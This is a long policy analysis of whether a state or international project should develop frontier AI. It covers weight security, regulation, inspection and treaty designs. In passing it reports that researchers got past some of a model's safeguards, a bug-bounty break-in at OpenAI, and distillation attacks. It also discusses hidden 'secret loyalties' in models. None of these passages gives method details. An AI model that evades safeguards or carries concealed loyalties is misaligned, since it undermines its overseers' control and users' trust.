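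Guarding the weights protects only part of a developer's lead. Another part is the methods and know-how behind better models, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers. A person can pass some of these on in a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they fill terabytes of storage, which gives the developer a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them, and because most staff can use a model without being able to read its weights.

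Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A project that sold no access to its models would largely avoid distillation, but the public could not use them.

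Keeping weights secret also protects less once somebody publishes a similar model. A commentary in CyberScoop cites early research suggesting that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, may match the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in cybersecurity. Even if this overstates GLM-5.2's abilities, good security may protect a capability for months rather than years.

### RAND's five security levels

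For a 2024 report, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skills, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attack that the system should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
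| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Skilled individuals, and capable groups making only a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by organised criminals or insiders | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A handful of operations by the world's strongest cyber powers |

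A system could meet any of these levels and still be breached. At SL4, it will "likely" stop most of the attacks in its class, but for SL5 RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim this.

Each level adds to the protections of the one below. At SL3, a company limits who can access the weights and has two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, with the most important protections in hardware, because the best state hackers may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. SL5 requires eight layers, and all weights except the copies that serve customers stay on a network with no outside connection.

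If each layer independently stopped half of all attacks, two layers would let through one attack in four, and eight layers would let through one in 256. Real layers are less independent, because a trusted employee may be able to get past several at once.

RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates. RAND also did not specify which level a particular model needs.

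### Where the companies stand in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. Either rating is too low for defence against China, which would require at least SL4.

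Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because outsiders can easily miss protections that a company keeps secret. But according to Faisal, Anthropic acknowledged in its own August risk report that state attackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws are outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer can yet stop them.

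*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an assessment from earlier in 2026, also places the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4. The company allows only approved programs to run on its computers, as SL4 requires. It also limits how fast data can leave its network, though SL4 would require hardware to enforce that limit.

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that the companies also have trouble with less capable intruders. In March Anthropic accidentally exposed information about an unreleased model and later the source code of one of its products. In April it learned that a few contractors had been using, without permission, several of its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors had access for several weeks, that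 Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took any weights.

In September researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026) as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Such programmes are good practice, and RAND includes them in SL2. The break-in doesn't show that the firm could have taken the weights, but a state would have far more people and time than Hacktron.

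The companies' plans to improve security are mostly vague. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluator METR, found that 11 companies' policies covered model weight security. OpenAI's policy requires extra security during development for models that reach its "Critical" level of capability, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds few details of what this would involve. An earlier review, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against states. It also found that Google DeepMind's plans went up to SL4 and that no company seemed to be on track. Anthropic has since published a roadmap with security goals for roughly the next year.

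The models most worth stealing may be ones the public can't use. In August Anthropic revealed a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Companies also keep versions without safeguards so that researchers can test what a model can do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends first protecting the riskiest internal models to SL4, the standard that would stop attackers in RAND's fourth class. This would be cheaper than moving the whole company to SL4 at once, and the company could learn from any mistakes before extending the measures.

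### Does the state have to build what it helps to protect?

Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding as evidence that private companies may not be able to secure very powerful AI. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise development. RAND's finding supports the claim that states must help with security, but not that they must build the AI themselves, although others could easily infer the second claim from the first.

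A government has several things that companies lack, including secret intelligence about foreign hackers, testers as skilled as those hackers, and legal powers to investigate job applicants. It can share all of these with a private developer, much as it already vets the staff of private defence contractors and sets rules for their secret work. Nevo himself proposed this kind of help in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a year after the RAND report.

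A state project would not begin at SL5 either. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI and also defend it against a determined attack by the strongest states. A state project would have to develop the same missing technology as a company. State ownership does not guarantee secrecy. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a centralised project to plan in detail for the theft of its own weights.

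The case for a state developer is stronger if good security is incompatible with selling the model. RAND found that developers would need new technology to serve customers at SL5. A company that had to keep its best model isolated for years might run out of money, whereas a publicly funded project could continue. Still, the government could pay a company to keep one dangerous model isolated while letting it sell weaker ones.

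### Is one project easier to defend than several companies?

In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson expect that, other things being equal, model weights would be harder to steal from a single project. They argue that it would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any one company, and closer access to the government's experts.

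Merging AI companies may not make their weights easier to protect, because part of the attack surface (all the places where an intruder might get in) grows with the number of people and buildings. In an invented example, four companies have 1,500 employees each, and every separate security system creates as much exposure as 1,000 employees. The companies' total exposure is 4 × (1,500 + 1,000) = 10,000. If they merge and keep all their staff, it falls to 6,000 + 1,000 = 7,000. The merged project becomes more exposed than the separate companies only if it grows beyond 9,000 people. A merger without much hiring would help, but a crash programme that hired quickly might not. A multinational project could have even more people and sites to protect, though its members might reduce the danger by splitting the encrypted weights between countries.

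Separate companies also give a thief several chances. If each of the four has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is about 34%. Against a terrorist who could use any of the four models, a single project is safer as long as its own risk is below 34%. But against a foreign government that wants only the best model, the project is safer only if its risk is below the leading company's 10%, and it could easily exceed that if it attracted more serious attacks.

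Hadshar and Davidson reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They think centralisation is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing them. A well-defended project would shut out many weaker attackers, but China is among the most capable and would have more reason to attack it.

They also worry that China would attack earlier, before the project had its defences in place. A spy who got in early could wait for a better model, even if stealing the weaker one available at first seems less harmful. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

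The extra motive may be smaller than it seemed when Hadshar and Davidson wrote in 2024, because the companies have since become very attractive targets. In September 2026, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. A project that combined every company's chips and researchers would still be an even more attractive target.

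### State security for several companies

The alternative to a state project is for the government to supply strong security to several companies, or require it of them. A common requirement would help because a company that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't, and it can't solve that problem alone.

Nevo's plan is the most detailed. He wants the White House to coordinate a programme lasting two to three years, with several kinds of help for the companies:

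- The NSA would share its methods for checking software, and DARPA would develop ways to prove that critical programs work as intended.
- Government agencies would design better background checks for staff with sensitive access. This might require changes to employment law, for which the nuclear industry offers a precedent.
- Intelligence agencies would test the companies' defences every three months and warn them of foreign plans to steal or sabotage AI.
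- The government would build small, very secure data centres that could run models but not pre-train them, and then full-scale ones.

The government would own the large data centres and operate them in partnership with companies, as it does with its national laboratories. Nevo estimates that the large centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even $50 billion would be about 7% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could together spend in 2026. The pilot centres could also be used to secure a model in an emergency, if it turned out to be dangerous after training.

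Others have worked on parts of such a programme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, begins to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements for data centres. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* calls for the government to work with developers on their internal models. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the intelligence agencies send classified warnings to the industry and that the government learn more about how companies protect their most advanced models.

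Nevo wants the government to have the tools ready without necessarily making anyone use them. This avoids slowing the companies down before it is necessary, but it may fail for the same reason security is weak now. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported no sign that the government would compel companies to act. A stricter version would set the required security level for each degree of dangerous capability and forbid a company from training a more capable model until it had reached that level. Inspectors would need access to the company's systems, and that access would also settle disputes like the one between Anthropic and RAND.

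The government would need enough skilled people to do all this, but CyberScoop's commentary criticizes Washington for cutting the resources of CISA and other agencies and leaving AI companies to fill the gap. A state project would need many of the same experts, so the shortage counts against both approaches.

If several companies kept their best models in one shared government data centre, they would recreate the single valuable target that Hadshar and Davidson worry about, and officials would have physical control of all the models. Separate sites would reduce both risks but cost more.

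Much of this work would be useful even if a government later created a project. Secure data centres and vetted staff take years to prepare, and a project founded in a hurry would have to start with whatever the companies already had. Brundage, who favours merging the existing developers, would also put security first.

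## Could regulation or partial state control do the job instead?

A government can help protect model weights without building the models, and it can control other parts of AI development from outside. The main alternatives to a project are stronger state control of private companies, international inspection, companies owned by shareholders all over the world, and a halt to frontier development.

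### How far control can go without ownership

The Cairo Review's essay on nationalisation describes four stages of state control. The examples in the table are American.

| Stage | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on large training runs and data centres, safety tests, news of incidents | Voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
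| Conditional permission | A say over who may use a model and whether the company may release it | Export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Operational integration | Models for secret work, secure sites, first call on chips and power | The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos |
| Ownership | The company or its assets | None among AI developers so far |

A government may not go through these stages in order. By early June 2026 the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, although nobody had settled who could decide whether such a model was safe to release.

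Even a government that could easily take over its AI companies may prefer not to. China has far more power over private firms than the United States has, but the essay predicts that it will keep steering them through licences, computing power and state contracts. A takeover might drive away the researchers who make the companies valuable.

### Anthropic and the US government in 2026

The year's first big dispute was over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Claude was already running on classified systems, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful uses were acceptable. Zafar reports that the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk (*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

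In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected infrastructure firms, to let them repair their own systems first. Until then the Trump administration had firmly opposed regulating AI, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

In May, the president cancelled a signing ceremony for an executive order on frontier models because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, PBS reported. The draft would have asked companies to submit models for review up to 90 days before release. The version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Companies take part voluntarily, and one clause rules out using the order to create a licensing system.

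On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

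The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said much weaker models could do the same things. According to a columnist in The Free Press who sits on one of Anthropic's advisory boards, the administration claimed the company had been unwilling to fix the problem, which Anthropic denies.

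On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with an additional safeguard. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's promises to the government, including earlier access for testing, quick warnings about misuse, computing power for government research, and work on a voluntary industry-wide standard. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026).

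### Did the government need to own anything?

Anthropic complied with the order within hours, although the government did not own the company. This is strong evidence that a state can stop an AI product without nationalising the developer. But the order covered only the use of two finished models. Anthropic could still train its next model, and the order would have done little about a model that was already dangerous while still inside the company.

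The government had the power to act, but its procedure for deciding how to use that power was weak. The Cairo Review describes White House officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and AI companies improvising a decision. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet it acted on a report from Amazon, whose cloud business also sells access to Claude.

It then restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone will misuse a model. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was the first time US export controls had covered an AI model itself. They add that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. Some have presumably become citizens, but a ban on foreign nationals could still bar many engineers from their own company's work.

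The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that the Commerce Department did exactly what the president's order had promised ten days earlier not to do. This may not breach the order, because the clause containing that promise limits only what the order itself authorises, and the department relied on export controls. But companies could hardly have planned for it. Critics also complain that the testing is voluntary in name only, since the government can punish a company that refuses. The tests are secret, and a company can't appeal the result.

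Congress could fix much of this without creating a project. A law could name the official who decides, publish the criteria, require evidence and allow a quick appeal. Anthropic itself wants the government to have legal power to block unsafe releases. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China already requires a security assessment before any public launch, and that more than 700 generative models had completed the official filing by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that checks before release needn't stop an industry, but weaker evidence that they catch dangerous abilities, because the Chinese rules also control what models may say.

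Making regulation fast enough is harder. The government and Anthropic took 18 days to resolve their dispute. If automated AI research made progress ten times faster, 18 days of research would produce roughly six months' worth of progress at the old pace. A regulator could stop a model first and examine the evidence later, as happened in June, but stopping one by mistake would then do much more harm. The people running a state project could react faster if they noticed the danger and wanted to stop.

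The Stimson Center worries instead that officials could use safety reviews to discipline companies they dislike. The fear is reasonable when the company in question had recently refused the Pentagon. But a state project would not remove the danger, because officials could give orders to its managers. Published criteria and independent courts would offer more protection.

The Center also believes that restricting access distracts from fixing the systems that hackers attack. It notes that the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027, and cites an estimate that openly published models are only six to nine months behind the frontier. Six months can still be valuable if defenders use them well, and the Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

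Foreign customers have learned that Washington can cut them off overnight. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model that anyone could run on their own machines. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this as a response to the controls. Z.ai can't have trained a model in a day, so the controls could only have affected the release's timing and marketing. Foreign customers' loss of trust is a more convincing harm, though they would have at least as much reason to worry if the US government owned the models.

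Stronger control of companies therefore works best against misuse of released models. Rules that apply equally to all American developers could also slow the race between them, but they would not slow the race with China and might even make it worse. The Cairo Review warns that each country may see the other's growing control over its AI companies as preparation for military use.

### Public stakes in AI companies

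In early June Trump also showed interest in public equity stakes in the leading AI companies. His administration had already bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed much larger stakes, with a public fund owning half of each frontier laboratory.

A government stake in AI companies would mainly affect who receives the profits. If the companies became enormously rich while many people lost their jobs, a public fund could share out some of the gains. A stake would do less for safety. The government can already order tests or block a release as a regulator, and owning shares could make it less willing to do so. If a six-month delay would cost a company $10 billion in profit, a government that owned half the company would lose $5 billion by ordering the delay, plus any lost taxes.

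An independent fund with non-voting shares would reduce this conflict, because the regulator wouldn't manage the investment, but it would give the government no additional control. A state that mainly wants influence could instead hold "golden shares", as China does in leading AI firms. These shares can carry special rights out of proportion to their size.

### Inspection instead of joint development

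Belfield's plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* begins with national rules. He wrote it in 2024, when Biden's executive order was still in force, and he suggests how each of the order's reporting requirements could develop into stricter rules.

| What companies had to report | What regulators could require later |
|---|---|
| Plans for a very large training run | A risk assessment, and eventually permission to begin |
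| Protection of the training process and the weights | Security standards that rise with the danger |
| Large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs | Regular usage reports and audits |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | Independent tests, and permission to release |

Companies that refused could not get enough chips for a frontier training run. The power to stop a run before it began would fix the largest weakness in the government's response in the June episode, which came only after release.

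An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would then align the national rules. It would set standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help its members share the benefits of AI. Belfield expects it to grow out of cooperation between national testing institutes, and to start with remote monitoring before sending inspectors into data centres.

The agency would need a way to make countries cooperate. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same rule to the most advanced AI chips. These chips quickly go out of date, so a country could not get round the agreement for long by stockpiling them.

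The chip industry is concentrated enough to make this conceivable. A register of advanced chips could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip were 1,000 kilometres further away than its owner claims, the reply would take at least 6.7 milliseconds longer.

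Critics of the nuclear comparison say that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, and that software is much harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield replies that testing will provide evidence about the danger, and that frontier training needs huge buildings and a great deal of electricity.

Belfield's second answer has become weaker. He assumed that progress would continue to depend largely on ever bigger training runs, and said his proposals would be much less compelling if better methods changed this. Rules that cover only training runs of at least 10^26 operations would miss most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. Regulators could set a lower threshold, or cover every company that owns a very large number of chips, whatever the size of its runs, but they would then have to supervise more low-risk work.

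A single project would face the same difficulty, because governments would have to detect secret training elsewhere to protect its monopoly. That requires much the same chip registers and inspections as regulation does, so an inspectorate is useful whether or not governments later set up a project.

Some supporters of inspection go further and see a "CERN for AI" as a distraction. They believe the main obstacle to AI safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research would not fix. Merging all the leading developers and pausing everyone else would help, but they think company heads would never accept it. They would rather have governments agree on red lines, meaning things that no developer may do, and then create an inspectorate to enforce them. Governments followed a similar order to protect the ozone layer, agreeing on a general convention first and detailed controls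 later.

This is a good argument against using scarce diplomatic effort on a laboratory that would only join the race. But strict inspection of American and Chinese data centres is politically difficult too. Several company heads have called for an agency like the IAEA, which is easy to do before a government proposes actual limits. Belfield himself thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, but an agency without China would leave the most important international rivalry in place. Inspection could also take a long time to develop. The IAEA agreed its model rules for inspections about thirteen years after its founding.

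### Companies that the whole world can invest in

Bostrom's "open global investment" model addresses resentment between countries and the concentration of power. One or more private companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments everywhere, including those of rival countries, could buy shares in the companies. A single country might be able to own up to 20%. The host government, probably the United States, would still regulate the companies but would promise not to seize them.

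Bostrom argues that property law is familiar and well tested, while a new institution designed for AGI would not be. Powerful people who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation. Foreign governments would also benefit if an American company succeeded, so they might be less desperate to overtake or sabotage it.

But wide ownership doesn't guarantee wide control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued 900, 90 and 10 shares of these classes respectively, the owners of the third class would have 1% of the company and about 85% of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread too, but founders might insist on a similar structure.

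In June 2026 the US government cut every foreign national off from an American company's best products with one letter, which is a serious problem for the model. Foreign shareholders would have kept their shares and their claim on profits but lost access to the technology, so a country that needs AI for its defence would still want its own developer. Bostrom expected that a host government might restrict sales and that rivals would continue their own projects. He replies that a purely American project would give those countries even less, and that shares might at least make them race less hard.

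He also suggests ways to make the host government's promise more credible. The company could put some of its data centres abroad, and several foreign countries could hold digital keys to those in the United States. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed messages from at least four of them to keep running, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut them down. The US government seems very unlikely to accept this for a technology it considers vital to its security. Moving model weights abroad would also give spies more places to steal them from.

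Bostrom describes ownership as half of the solution and leaves the safety rules to governments. Because ordinary regulation may be too slow, he suggests placing officials inside the company or setting up a board to monitor it continuously. His model is an alternative to state ownership, but it still depends on good regulation and does not by itself prevent a company from losing control of its AI.

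### A halt first and a project later

In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* objects that it would criminalise AI that already exists. Congress has not passed the bill. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

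A ban is meant to prevent loss of control, and it would also end the race among American companies. A law that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late, so legislators have to name earlier warning signs, some of which will probably appear in useful products. The narrower ban has a clearer target but a similar problem, since AI already does much of the ordinary programming at the companies that build it. Either law would leave China free to continue. Supporters can answer that the United States is more likely to persuade China to stop if it is willing to stop too, but they would need a treaty to be confident that China would.

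In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how such a treaty could end. He assumes the NATO countries and China agree to limit the computing power used to train any one model. People could keep using AI at least as capable as today's. Progress would slow but not stop, because developers would still find better methods and data. The countries would raise the limit in steps once they had met certain conditions.

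One possible condition, which Finke takes from an earlier proposal, is that countries first create a global AI project under international monitoring. The project could then go beyond the limit while everyone else remained bound by it. Finke thinks this condition would be easy to verify but only a moderately good sign that the danger has fallen, because countries could create the project before anyone had solved the safety problems.

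He also sees political obstacles. Governments might not want to create an organisation that could become powerful relative to any one of them. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the restrictions in force by refusing to join.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year treaty that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave after four months' notice, a period Finke chose partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long.

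This design favours any country that wants to resume development. The members must agree on the conditions or on an extension, so one determined country could block both and wait for the treaty to expire. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, though the United States and China would probably each insist on joining it. He also assumes that members could not switch off one another's data centres, so the main penalty for cheating would be damage to a country's reputation. That may not deter a country that expects to gain a decisive military advantage.

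A project that began after a halt would have much less reason to hurry than one a government set up to win a race. The inspectors who enforced the halt could also monitor the project from its first day. But by then the United States and China would already have reached the most difficult agreement. They might be able to use the same inspectors to let several companies resume carefully, so supporters of a single project would still have to show that it was safer.

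## What would the project do, and what would be left out of it?

Developing advanced AI involves several jobs, and a government could give a project all of them or only a few. Somebody has to supply the chips and data centres, pre-train the models, do safety research, test the models, adapt them to particular uses and sell access to them. Somebody also has to decide what armed forces may do with the models, and make rules for all other developers.

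Three proposals differ in how much the project would do. Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought note sketches a narrow project that may only pre-train and test models. In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond describes a project centred on safety. Forethought's international plan would have a project do nearly everything.

| Function | Hadshar and Davidson | Hammond | Forethought's international plan |
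|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Enough for the project's own training and tests | Government-owned, some with no outside connection | Spread over member countries, half in the United States |
| Pre-training | Only the project | Companies, but the riskiest runs take place in government data centres | Companies working for the project |
| Safety research and testing | The project tests each model | Companies must do research together and accept tests | The project tests each model before release |
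| Fine-tuning and sales | Several competing companies | Companies, as now | The project, or companies that it licenses |
| Military use | Left open | Left open, though a civilian agency is in charge | No general ban, but a promise to respect cooperating countries' sovereignty |
| Rules for everyone else | No other frontier pre-training in the West | Three levels of control for all US companies | No unapproved frontier training in member countries, and trade penalties elsewhere |

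### A project that may only pre-train and test

In Hadshar and Davidson's design, the project would give several private companies access to models close to its best. The companies would fine-tune these models (train them further for particular uses) and compete to sell the results.

Each restriction guards against a different danger. Allowing only one organisation to pre-train frontier models would end the domestic race to pre-train them. The duty to share would stop the project from keeping its most useful abilities to itself or charging monopoly prices. Limits on earning money would stop it from building up wealth that the legislature doesn't control. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest forbidding it to buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians, so that it can't use its position to gain more power.

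They also worry about "secret loyalties", which are hidden biases in an AI towards the interests of its developers or some other small group. If several companies worked closely with the project's models, more outside experts could notice such a bias. But every product would be built from the same few models, so a bias the companies missed would spread to all of the products.

Restricting the project to pre-training and testing would be hard, because testers would have to train a newly pre-trained model to follow instructions and use tools before they could find out whether it could carry out a cyberattack or do AI research. The project would then have a working AI agent more capable than anything it shared. Rules could forbid staff to use the agent for anything except tests, but the project would still be able to use it for other things, so the design mainly limits what the project may sell.

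Somebody would also have to decide how far the shared models should lag behind the best one. If companies received the best model immediately, the project would have little special power, but any flaw missed in testing would reach every customer. A year's delay would allow more careful testing, but it would also leave the project's staff a year ahead of everybody else.

Hadshar and Davidson accept that such limits are easier to reverse than competition. A company that stops offering good products loses customers to its rivals, but a project that stopped sharing would only be breaking a rule.

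### Hammond's "Manhattan Project for AI safety"

Hammond's title suggests a research programme, but his plan involves a good deal of compulsion. The leading AI companies would have to join a public-private venture under officials from the Energy Department or another civilian agency. They would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and do safety research together. Their other duties would depend on how dangerous the work was, as in laboratories that handle germs:

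- **Green:** Companies carry on as before with low-risk work that uses or extends existing models.
- **Orange:** For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, companies disclose their plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private.
- **Red:** Companies may do the most dangerous research, including the largest training runs, only in secure government data centres and under official supervision.

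The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under US jurisdiction, including those outside the venture.

In 2023, almost all commercial work would have been Green. If the line had stayed just above GPT-4, most of what the leading companies now train would be Orange or Red. Hammond wanted the lines to be adjustable, so whoever adjusted them would decide how much of the industry the state controlled.

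The project would also build AI. Hammond wants the government to train models far more powerful than companies can profitably build, including some that may be dangerous, to learn what they can do years before such models reach the market. Researchers would deliberately train some models to behave badly, and outside scientists could study how large models work internally. He thought several billion dollars would be enough. Companies have since increased their spending enormously, but at the rental prices in Epoch AI's estimate, $5 billion would still buy between 1.3 × 10^27 and 3.1 × 10^27 operations, at least 13 times the computing used for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

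This is therefore not a safety-only project, although it would leave the companies in private hands. It might well be the first to create a dangerously capable model. Hammond would rather encounter such a model in an isolated data centre than on the open market, and thinks doing so could provide solid evidence for stopping AI development altogether. His argument is good if the isolation works and nobody steals the model or the methods behind it. Otherwise the government would have caused the danger to arrive sooner. A laboratory that studied only existing models would avoid this risk, but it would discover new dangers later than this project would.

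### The full project and its ban on outside training

Forethought's international plan would pay one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, using training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Member countries would decide which goals and limits to build into the models, when to release them, and whether a company may sell them. Brundage's project would do similar work in stages, starting with secure chips and data centres. It would then concentrate on safety research, and only after that pool the companies' resources to build much more capable models. Finally, it would distribute the benefits around the world, mostly through weaker versions of its best models. Security comes first because pooling everyone's methods without good security would make them easier to steal.

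A full project also needs a ban on frontier training elsewhere, because otherwise it only adds another developer. In the earlier invented example, five companies with a 5% risk each had a total risk of about 23%. A careful new project with a 1% risk would raise that total by slightly less than one percentage point if it joined the companies, but would lower it to 1% if it replaced them.

Even without a ban, a project could help by making the companies safer. In a discussion of the Forethought note, Davidson argued that one responsible developer could do this by publishing a reliable way to make AI safe, or strong evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power. If the project's methods halved each company's risk, the total in the example would fall to about 13%. A commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable methods to their competitors. A publicly funded project would have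 less reason to keep them secret, which is one reason for a public safety laboratory even without a ban.

Other projects would add a frontier developer on purpose. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) suggests that countries other than the United States and China pool their pre-training, data and talent. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in these countries. The project might make its members less dependent on American and Chinese AI, but it would also add a competitor to the race.

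### What enforcing the ban would require

Governments would first have to define what they were banning. Forethought's draft treaty sets a threshold of 10^27 operations for a training run, which the project could change later. Members could allow larger runs outside the project only if the project approved them and inspectors confirmed that the resulting models could not do much to automate AI research. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than a tenth of that many operations, so a company could build models close to the frontier without needing approval.

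Models also gain much of their ability after pre-training. Kaplan points out that they learn to write code and solve science problems during reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that rules built around pre-training would weaken if progress moved to later stages. It also said there was growing evidence that progress from larger pre-training runs was ending. Pre-training has kept improving since, but the warning about the rules is still sound.

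This is a particular problem for Hadshar and Davidson's narrow project, because a company could take a shared model and use reinforcement learning to make it more dangerous than the project intended. The project could prevent this by keeping the weights and letting companies fine-tune models only on its own machines, where it could limit the computing power they used. But it would then learn a lot about the companies' businesses and could end any company's access.

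Inspectors would also have to find secret training runs. On Epoch AI's figures, a run of 10^26 operations would keep roughly 33,000 to 79,000 H100 chips busy for 100 days. That is at most half a per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. backslashN concludes from Anthropic's low computing figures that it may soon be impossible, if it isn't already, for governments to monitor every group of chips large enough to be dangerous. Some plans for international agreements assumed that governments could do this.

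Belfield's plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would at least make hiding chips harder. Governments would register the most advanced chips, record who held each one, and audit the owners at random. Later chips would have built-in monitoring features. However, developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites, which would be harder to spot than one large data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists six start-ups working on this, with about $146 million of funding in total. That is very little for the industry, but somebody evading a ban wouldn't need the method to be cheap or efficient.

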